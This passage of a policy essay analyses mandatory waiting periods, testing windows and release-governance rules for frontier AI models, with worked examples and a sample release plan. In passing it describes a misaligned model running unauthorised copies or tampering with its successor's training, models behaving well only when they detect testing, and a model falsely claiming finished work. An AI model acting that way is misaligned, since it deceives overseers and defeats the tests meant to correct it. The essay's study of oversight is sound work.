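Wang's waiting period applies separately to each checkpoint. The developer files checkpoints throughout training and tests each for X days, but can keep training in the meantime. Wang considered blocking further training too, but expected that developers would then select fewer checkpoints for testing, and that research ideas would pile up during the wait and could produce a sudden jump when training resumed. A legislature would set X, and might raise it as models develop problems that take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many agents work together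 or when one agent with a memory works for weeks.

Wang decides whether a model must wait by comparing it with the last model that completed its wait. If each model were compared only with its immediate predecessor, a company could avoid waiting by improving in small steps. Suppose the threshold is 5 points on a capability index and a company makes three improvements of 2 points each. No single improvement reaches the threshold, but the third model is 6 points above the last one that waited, so the rule covers it. The rule also sets a minimum capability level so that harmless models don't have to wait. A developer that says a model is not covered and later finds that it is would face the penalty.

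In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a specific incident, such as a harmful model that a newly trained one could counter. A standards body or the legislature would then confirm or revoke the permission within a set time.

Wang applies the wait to internal use because the danger can begin there. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made this argument in general terms and added that even storing a powerful model is risky if someone can steal it. Apollo Research says a misaligned model inside a company might, for example, run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Either could happen during a wait that applied only to public release.

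Amodei's narrower proposal is a wait of 60 to 90 days, during which staff could use the new model for anything except making future frontier models more capable. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei also wants a law to require risk assessments and outside testing, but these would be separate duties, so a company could meet the waiting requirement by leaving the model idle.

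Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, counted from the end of training, and Parekh notes that safety and security work is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. METR had ten business days, which is also 14 calendar days, with two of Anthropic's models in September, so the waiting period would not have given METR more time.

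The AI Futures Project would let companies use a model for AI research only after a waiting period, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. Age is easier to check than capability, although the group also considers a rule based on a capability score. An auditor would have to examine a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies used them as loopholes.

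With this lag, the public would probably have a model months before it helped with any AI research. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage because outsiders would see what a model could do before it influenced its successors.

### How much a wait slows research

A company keeps working with its previous model during the waiting period for a new one. Suppose the previous model makes research 1.8 times as fast as people working alone, and the new one would make it 2 times as fast. Sixty days with the old model then achieve as much as 54 days with the new one, so a 60-day wait loses six days of progress. If the new model would instead double the speed that the old one allows, the loss is 30 days. The same wait therefore causes a larger loss when progress is faster, and the losses add up over several generations of models.

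Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to test the two waiting periods Amodei proposed. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They conclude that his proposals would not gain the year or two he had hoped for in an earlier essay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both analyses use the same group's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that the results are very uncertain, and generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement.

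In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) uses a simpler method and reaches a higher figure for Anthropic's 14-day wait. Six more generations of models, each with a 14-day wait, would add up to 84 days, assuming no progress happens during the waits. Häggström considers even that hopelessly inadequate. A wait of a few weeks would clearly do little to slow AI research, but it could still be useful for guaranteeing time for tests that can be finished within it.

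### A model filed on 1 March

Neither Amodei's wait nor the nine-month lag would stop a company from selling a new model on the day training finished. To protect safety tests from the pressure of a launch date, the wait has to also cover public release, which Wang lists as one possible version of the rule.

Under such a rule, a developer files the hash of its finished model on 1 March, and the 60-day wait ends on 30 April. In late March, a rival announces an event for 10 April. The developer's sales staff want to launch on 9 April, but the wait has three weeks left, so the testing team doesn't have to argue that its work matters more than the rival's event. The company can show the model on 9 April, but customers can't use it until 30 April.

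On 20 April, day 50, testers find that the model often claims to have finished work that it hasn't done. The developer spends two weeks retraining it and has a corrected version on 4 May. Retraining changes the weights, so this version has a new hash. If it counts as a new model under the rule, its waiting period ends on 3 July, 64 days later than the original's.

That gives the company a strong reason not to retrain. If it decides the fault is tolerable, it can launch on 30 April. It might also add a filter that catches some of the false claims, which leaves the weights and the hash unchanged, even if retraining would work better. A long second wait therefore puts companies at a disadvantage when they find faults late and fix them properly.

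Having no second wait would be worse, because the company could release the corrected version on 4 May without testing it, and retraining can create new faults. The most sensible rule is probably a shorter second wait, with its length depending on how much the developer changed. A 20-day wait for a modest correction would allow release on 24 May. The auditor, not the developer, should judge whether the correction was modest. The testers should repeat all the main tests, not only the one the model failed.

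Frequent filing reduces this problem. If the developer had also filed a later checkpoint on 1 April, that checkpoint's waiting period would end on 31 May, and the developer could release it then if it did not have the same fault.

A full second wait of 60 days would have delayed GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the cancelled GPT-6.1, if its final version finished training after OpenAI's restart on 1 October. The model was on sale by 17 November, but the wait would have kept it off the market until at least 30 November.

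### When the clock should start

Developers could try to shorten the wait by filing an unfinished model. Whether this works depends on which version starts the waiting period. Wang mentions three possibilities: the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to represent the model the company eventually uses. In the example, the developer might also have filed a first checkpoint on 1 February and a fairly similar one on 15 February.

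| Version that starts the 60 days | Final model is free | Days testers have with the final model |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint, filed 1 February | 2 April | 32 |
| Similar checkpoint, filed 15 February | 16 April | 46 |
| Final model, filed 1 March | 30 April | 60 |

If the waiting period starts when the developer files its first checkpoint, the objection succeeds, because the developer can file a crude checkpoint in February and still launch in time for the rival's event. The objection fails under Wang's preferred wording, because filing a checkpoint starts the waiting period for that checkpoint only.

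A drawback of Wang's strict rule is that any change to the weights, however trivial, starts a new wait. Accepting similar checkpoints avoids this but again leaves some room for gaming, since the developer will always say that the early version was close enough, as OpenAI did with o3. An auditor could run the same tests on both versions and count the earlier days only if the results matched.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project start the waiting period at the end of training, but a law would still have to say how much further training makes a new model. Developers often continue to train a model after its main training run, sometimes after release. A developer could declare a model finished, let the waiting period run, and describe the next month of reinforcement learning as an update. A hash at least establishes which version the developer filed and when.

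Even a hash covers only the weights, and a developer can greatly change what a model can do by replacing the tools and software around it. The filing should therefore describe these too, and a major change, such as giving the model free access to the internet, should require more testing.

### Releases on day 60

A minimum waiting period can easily become the norm. If the minimum were 60 days, companies would plan launches for day 60, and releases would cluster there, much as FDA approvals cluster before the agency's review deadlines.

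Such bunching need not be harmful, because a model released on day 60 has still had 60 days of tests, and the releases would fall on different calendar dates. Unlike the FDA, which damages its record by missing a deadline, a company breaks the rule only by releasing too early, so it is free to take 80 days.

But the company has its own reasons not to take 80 days. Once it has invited journalists for day 60, a tester with a new doubt on day 58 faces the same pressure as before. The wait protects only the first 60 days of testing. Regulators could check for this by recording release dates. If hardly any of a few dozen releases came later than day 61, it would be fair to suspect that companies were treating the end of the wait as the approval.

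Whether this makes things worse than now depends on the length of the wait. Outside testers have mostly had one or two weeks, so a norm of 60 days would be a great improvement. But 10 calendar days include only six to eight working days, and a company that now gives testers four weeks could cut that to ten days and truthfully say that it follows the law. The objection is therefore a good one against Wang's opening figure, but much weaker against 60 days. Wang also mentions a wait that lasts until the developer meets some condition. Requiring both a fixed minimum and the completion of tests agreed beforehand would deal with most of the problem.

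### Whether the time would be well spent

A longer waiting period doesn't help testers who don't know what to look for. Under the assumption used earlier for GPT-4, testers would have a 15 percent chance of finding a dangerous ability within 10 days, a 63 percent chance within 60 days and a 78 percent chance within 90 days. If no existing test can reveal the ability, the chance is zero in all three cases.

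METR's trouble in measuring the strongest models shows that this is a real limitation in 2026. Apollo Research also lists evaluation awareness among the weaknesses of late testing. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well for all 60 days. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and testing the model for longer doesn't examine those.

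Supporters can reply that a guaranteed window makes longer tests worth planning. Few evaluators would design a five-week experiment if they expected to have the model for ten days. Some problems, such as those of agents on very long tasks, also take time to appear, and no amount of preparation would reveal them within a week. These are good arguments for a wait of a month or more, but they don't justify a wait with no testing requirement, which would give a company no reason to pay for better tests. This objection doesn't apply to waits meant to slow AI research, since they work whether or not anyone tests the model.

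### Rivals who do not wait

A company that waits voluntarily loses time to its competitors. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei wrote when he delayed the start of training for Anthropic's next model by six weeks (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Constantin reports that Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before. Anthropic committed to waiting 14 days while recommending that everyone wait at least 60, which is good evidence that companies won't wait long alone. A law that binds all the American companies would solve this part of the problem.

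A US law can't bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead in raw capability at about four to eight months, while Parekh reports that Amodei puts it at six to twelve months at most. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by four months, which is as long as the low end of the AI Futures Project's range.

The AI Futures Project replies that the lead would not shrink by the full amount. Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using ideas discovered in the United States, so they would slow down too. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if American development stopped entirely, and the government could lift the restrictions if China came close. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) adds that the United States has about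 nine times as much computing power for AI, and argues that this matters more than a few months' head start as AI takes over more of the research. Parrack says the argument could fail if, for instance, China pooled its computers or export controls on chips broke down.

These untested estimates all come from people who want AI development to slow down. By these estimates, a 60-day wait seems tolerable because it leaves training and sales untouched. The nine-month lag is riskier. It is longer than the low estimates of the lead, and it would have its largest effect when AI was improving fastest, which is also when falling behind would be most dangerous.

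### Useful models that arrive late

Waits on internal research don't delay sales, so customers lose little from Amodei's proposal or the nine-month lag. A wait on release deprives them only of the new model's improvement over the one they already have, and most people can manage for 60 days with a model that was recently the best in the world. Their loss is far smaller than that of patients who have no other treatment while they wait for a drug.

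Some writers object that delaying public release would also do harm. In *Beware delaying public deployment*, the AI Futures Project argues that holding models back from the public while companies use them internally widens the gap between what insiders and outsiders know, and lets a few people gain power from AI that nobody else can examine. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, estimates that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between February and September 2026. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research.

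In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes a similar change to Amodei's rule. A model would have to be publicly available for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor. Millions of users would then find faults that a small testing team might miss.

Patel's version would make calendar pressure worse in one respect. The 90 days would start only at release, so each day of testing before release would also delay the next model. His version would also expose the public to any dangerous abilities the model has. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that holding a model back probably helps against misuse in the short term. OpenAI had good reason to keep Astra's strongest hacking abilities from most users.

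These objections defeat a wait that applies only to public release. They are much weaker against a wait that also blocks internal use, because insiders then have to wait too. After the tests, a company could release the model publicly and start using it internally on the same day, though a longer wait could still apply to using it for AI research.

### Catching a breach

All three proposals leave the penalty open, and without one a waiting period is only advisory. For example, a company that launches a new model 20 days early might earn an extra $30 million a day, or $600 million in total. If it keeps that money even if caught, and has a 50 percent chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $1.2 billion to make the breach unprofitable. Outsiders see much less of internal use, so the chance of detection would be lower and the fine would have to be higher.

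In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says companies should remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Liability is a useful addition to a waiting period, but it applies only after someone has suffered harm, so a company that broke the waiting period without hurting anyone would pay nothing.

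Secret internal use is the harder problem, because a filed hash doesn't stop a company from running an unfiled model on computers that no auditor watches. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that any delay to internal use therefore depends on auditors who can verify what all of a company's computers are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think thorough auditing could limit the error in accounts of a company's computer use to about 6 percent, even if the company was trying to deceive the auditors. At a large developer, 6 percent of the computers might still be enough for a good deal of forbidden research.

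Dean and Larsen would rather limit the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable, which falls from 66 to 20 percent in their example. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, finds such a cap about as good as a delay or slightly better. It describes using both as ideal, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has more effect later. But a cap doesn't guarantee testing time for any particular model. It also can't replace a wait on public release, which is by far the easiest kind to enforce, since anyone can see when a model goes on sale and compare the date with the filing.

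## Keeping the release date apart from the safety decision

A waiting period guarantees testers some time, but when it ends the company still has to decide whether the results are good enough. Other measures could protect that decision by setting in advance who makes it and by what standard, and by making public how it was made. Some company policies and laws already include parts of these measures.

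### Announcing the date after the sign-off

OpenAI invited its staff to a party for GPT-4o before the tests for catastrophic risks had begun. Once a company has announced a launch, holding the model back causes extra problems, such as embarrassment, wasted bookings and disappointed customers.

This extra cost can change the decision. The earlier approval threshold was U / (U + D), or about 9 percent when releasing a dangerous model (D) does ten times as much harm as withholding a useful one (U). If cancelling an announced launch costs the company A, whether or not the model is dangerous, the company's own threshold rises to (U + A) / (U + D). When A equals U, that is 2/11, or about 18 percent. A model with a 15 percent chance of being dangerous would then fail before the announcement but pass after it, on the same evidence.

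The remedy is to announce no release date until the safety sign-off. This rule must also cover private promises to big customers and investors, since breaking those costs money too. A company with a fixed annual conference can still hold it and decide late what to present. OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o would have made this possible.

People who run launches defend release dates as a way to coordinate work, since engineers have to reserve computers and support staff have to learn the product before an AI launch. An internal target does this as well as a public date. OpenAI had an internal target of October for GPT-6.1 Astra and dropped it when the tests went badly. Without a public date, customers and journalists would get perhaps a week's notice instead of a month's, but that matters little for a model that people use over the internet. A phone maker that builds a model into a device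 has a harder problem because the factory needs a date, but it could ship the phone with an older model and update it later.

### A decider who does not own the launch

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises on releases. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and chair. The chief executive or designee can also decide on a release without the group, so the group cannot hold up a release by delaying its advice. The board may reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require its approval before a launch.

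An AI company could give a small panel a veto over releases, modeled on the independent technical authority that investigators recommended for NASA. The panel would report to the board, and its members' pay would not depend on launches or sales. Complete independence is impossible inside a company where most employees own shares, so at least one member should come from outside. OpenAI has begun to address conflicts of interest among the outside assessors it invited in November, with protocols that cover disclosures, cooling-off periods and disputes. Those assessors have no vote on releases.

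A veto is also of little use if the panel has nobody to analyse results. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whoever is right, the leaders who want a launch usually also control the reviewers' budget, so the board should set that budget instead.

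Safety staff with a veto may delay too much, as critics accuse the FDA of doing. Suppose the panel's members feel the full blame for a dangerous release but only a third of the loss from withholding a useful model. They would block a release once the probability of danger passed 1/31, or about 3 percent, when the threshold should be 9 percent. The company would have replaced a bias toward release with one toward delay.

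Two rules would limit this. First, the chief executive could overrule the panel, but only by giving the board written reasons before the release. Second, each hold could expire after ten business days unless the panel renewed it and stated what evidence would end it. When a hold expires, the question should go to the board. The model should never be released automatically, because the panel would then face another deadline that favors approval.

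### Pass marks written down before testing

Setting pass marks for AI models before the test results come in can protect testers, as the two-month rule protected the FDA's vaccine reviewers in 2020.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group then makes an overall judgement, which can take account of flaws in a test. Some judgement is unavoidable, since a test may break or a model may recognise that it is being tested. To keep a launch date from influencing that judgement, a company could let reviewers be stricter than the pass mark whenever they see fit, but require the panel's written consent to be more lenient. OpenAI already takes the stricter course sometimes, and says in its governance framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

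The plan should also fix how many times the team may run a test, because a tester under pressure can find a reason to discount a failed attempt and try again. If a dangerous model has a 5 percent chance of passing each attempt by luck, its chance of passing at least once is 14 percent in three attempts and 40 percent in ten.

A safety framework needs to set a standard for safeguards as well as for capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined the Critical level for hacking but not the safeguards that would make a Critical model acceptable. Development was supposed to halt until OpenAI had specified them, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But it announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra had reached it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*,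 the company's stated reason was that the document, most of which dated from 2023, no longer suited the models it was building. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after the announcement. Updating an outdated rule is sensible, but people who write a standard while a product is waiting for approval will find it hard to keep that product from influencing what they write.

### When a rival releases first

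A rival's launch can affect the standard itself, as well as the date. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. Three conditions apply:

- OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
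- Its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

There is a reasonable argument for a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival releases a model without them. Suppose that 100 people would try to misuse OpenAI's model, and 80 of them would switch to the rival's if it refused. Strict safeguards would stop only 20 people while inconveniencing every honest user. But OpenAI would have to estimate how many would switch, probably within days of the rival's release and while its sales were suffering. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would set the minimum for all of them.

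OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause publicly. The clause would be safer if it required the panel's consent and a delay, for example 30 days, between the public acknowledgement and any weaker safeguard. OpenAI could then still change the standard in response to a rival's launch, but not in the same week.

Other companies make allowances for competitors in different ways. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February, TIME reported that the company promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The promise therefore would not require a delay if they believed Anthropic was second. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025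 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework better protects the safety decision. A model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company cannot make the model generally available until a corporate governance body finds that argument adequate. But the framework sets no minimum time for testing, and the governance body is part of the company that wants to launch the model.

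### Reviews at each step, and smaller first releases

OpenAI now reviews a model's safety at several stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises the policy OpenAI published in November. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research systems to use by staff, and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI can withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

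Before staff can use a model in their normal work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions and how easy it is to monitor. One set of tests replays records of real work with the company's coding tool. Once staff start using the model, it has access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, which OpenAI describes as a major change in risk. Before a public release, the company runs more tests, brings in outsiders for its most capable models, and looks again at the alerts from staff use.

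This should reduce calendar pressure, because the final decision no longer depends on one rushed week. But there is no published minimum time a model must spend with staff, so a late training run could still shorten that stage. The Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decision at each stage but is not required to, although a committee of the board oversees the process.

OpenAI's plans for safety cases before training runs are less advanced. In September it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new abilities bring new kinds of behaviour.

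A staged release to the public extends the same idea. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000. Testers who read 2,000 conversations have an 18 percent chance of seeing it. If the first group of customers has 50,000 conversations, the fault is over 99 percent likely to occur in at least one, although the company still has to notice it. OpenAI's framework lists gradual release to wider groups as a possible safeguard, and the EU's code also counts staged access as one, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

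Staged release works poorly where a single misuse, such as getting help with a biological weapon, would be a catastrophe. It also fails if the stages advance on fixed dates. The panel should have to approve each expansion, using what the company has learned from the previous group.

### More time for new evidence, and a second look

Reviewers at the FDA and the NRC can't use their own questions as a reason to extend a deadline. METR learned of a possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only two days before sending its draft report.

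A right to more time would let testers extend a test without the launch team's permission. The company should write down the triggers beforehand:

- a new version of the model
- a broken test
- a result near a pass mark
- signs that the model knows it is being tested.

The first extension could be automatic and last five business days. Any further extension would need the panel's agreement, which protects the company from an evaluator who never feels ready.

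Some approvals will still be rushed, for example when a new model can stop an attack in progress. These should get a second review, as Cohen and colleagues proposed for drugs approved before holidays. "Rushed" has to be defined in advance, and could cover any approval where the team dropped or shortened a planned test, the chief executive overruled the panel, or the company had already announced a date.

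AI companies have an advantage here over drug regulators. If a model runs on a company's own computers, the company can withdraw it within hours. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of its release. The second look at such a model can therefore come a few weeks after launch, without delaying the release. Once a company releases the weights for download, it can't take them back, so the second look has to come before the release.

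Every six months, OpenAI already checks whether its most capable models need an updated risk report under EU rules, but it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a report that may soon be out of date, but the new model may be late, and people may keep using the old one for much longer than a month. The exception should lapse if the new model isn't released within the month.

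Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, a schedule it set in February 2026. A launch date puts less pressure on a report with its own timetable, but a strong new model can appear between two reports.

### What the law requires by release day

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to setting a minimum testing time. Independent experts led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, and the code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, as the code's chairs explain in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute.

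The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose requirements are compulsory. New York's RAISE Act, which now closely follows California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Energy Department would run a testing programme.

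| Rule | What the developer must do by release | Minimum testing time |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Assess the risks and send a report to the EU's AI Office | None that binds; 20 business days as a guide |
| SB 53 | Publish a transparency report | None |
| RAISE Act | Publish a similar report | None |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Take part in federal testing | None |

The deadline for the EU report is somewhat flexible. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The duty to assess the risks is firmer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must complete the whole risk assessment process before releasing a new model or significantly updating one, and that this goes far beyond current industry practice.

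California requires a developer to publish its report no later than the release and to include the release date in it, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. This applies to all frontier developers, not only large ones (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* sets out the duties of each). A company could therefore finish its tests on Monday, then publish the report and launch on Tuesday. Large developers must also assess the risks of using models internally, which at least covers the months before a launch.

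The version New York's legislature originally passed in 2025 was stricter. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor. The ban would have given the state a reason to question a rushed approval, though it set no minimum time either.

The federal bill would forbid developers from releasing an advanced model unless they take part in the testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. That could delay a launch, but how long the tests took would depend on the officials running them. OpenAI also says it wants mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Until Congress acts, the company supports several Californian bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors.

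These rules all deal with documents or participation in testing, and none guarantees testers a set number of days. There is a reasonable case for starting this way. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. But that evidence will be of little use for studying calendar pressure if the reports omit the testing dates.

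### Publishing the dates of the tests

GPT-4o shows why vague descriptions of testing aren't enough. The model had one week of tests for catastrophic risks. In a submission that appears in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of it for several months before launch. The two figures cover different tests, so a reader who saw only one of them would be misled.

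A useful release report would include:

- the date each testing team received each version, and whether that version was the one released
- the working days each team had, and the planned tests it did not finish
- every change to the release date after testing began, with the reason
- the names of those who signed off, the date, and any decision to overrule them.

METR's dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max already contains much of this information. None of it would help anyone misuse a model, and launch plans have little commercial value after launch. With a few hundred such reports, researchers could compare rushed releases with others, as they have done for drugs.

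Companies may still publish the right documents and ignore what is in them, as the Belfer Center's findings suggest. California's fines are also small, at most $1 million per violation according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. The company in the earlier example, which gained $30 million for each day it launched early, would earn that back in 48 minutes. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaking the AI Act. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, which is enough to influence a launch.

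However, California's law makes some promises binding. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't. If a company writes 20 business days of testing into its framework, that becomes a legal duty, though the penalty for breaking it is small.

The company can also change the framework, and then has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. It could shorten its testing time on Monday, launch on Tuesday, and tell the public a month later. Legislators could prevent this by requiring that any change that weakens a safeguard take effect only 30 days after it is published.

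Late publication is a problem even for ordinary safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short report that includes safety results, three weeks later, on 16 April. That is a long delay when a company may replace the model within months. Any rule about release day should therefore apply from the first day the public can use a model, whatever the company calls it.

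Some pressure is never written down, so reports also have to draw on what staff know. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. 日本時事新聞 reports that, under the company's incident policy, any employee can also propose that it disclose a case of misbehaviour. If employees could also propose disclosing a change to a release date, a shortened test would be harder to hide.

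### A one-page release plan

The following plan is for a hypothetical model that runs on the company's own computers. The panel consists of the head of safety, a board member and an outside expert. The company's developer conference is on 25 May 2027.

| Date in 2027 | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | File the tests, pass marks, number of attempts and fallback model | Panel |
| 5 April | Freeze the model and give it to all testers | Head of research |
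| 30 April | Testing ends after 20 business days | Lead tester, who can extend it once by five business days |
| 7 May | Testers deliver their reports | Lead tester |
| 12 May | Approve, approve with limits, or hold | Panel; the chief executive can overrule it in writing to the board |
| 13 May | First day the company may announce a date | Head of product |
| 20 May | Release to 1 percent of customers | Head of product |
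| 3 June | Release to everyone, or hold | Panel |

On 28 April an outside team finds that a software fault has ruined a week of its hacking tests. The lead tester uses the automatic extension, so testing ends on 7 May and every later date moves by a week. The panel now meets on 19 May, the company can announce a date from 20 May, and the first customers get the model on 27 May, two days after the conference. Nobody has to ask the head of product for permission, and the company breaks no promise because it hasn't announced a date yet.

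In the repeated tests, the model meets three of its four pass marks but misses the fourth because it is slightly too good at finding security flaws. On 19 May the panel can approve it with limits, such as restricting that ability to trusted testers, but only if the safeguards meet the mark filed in March. If they don't, the panel holds the model and states what would change its decision, and the company presents the fallback model at the conference.

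If the developer retrains the model to fix the problem, the new version needs to go through the main tests again. Suppose the panel sets ten business days for this and the corrected version is ready on 1 June. Testing then ends on 14 June. With the same time as before for reports and a decision, the panel would meet on 24 June and the first customers would get the model on 2 July.

The company may decide that a July launch is too late and release the original model anyway. Under this plan, the chief executive would have to overrule the panel in writing, the board would have a chance to stop the release, and the public report would record the decision. The release would also count as rushed, so people who took no part in the approval would have to review it within a few weeks and could restrict the model.
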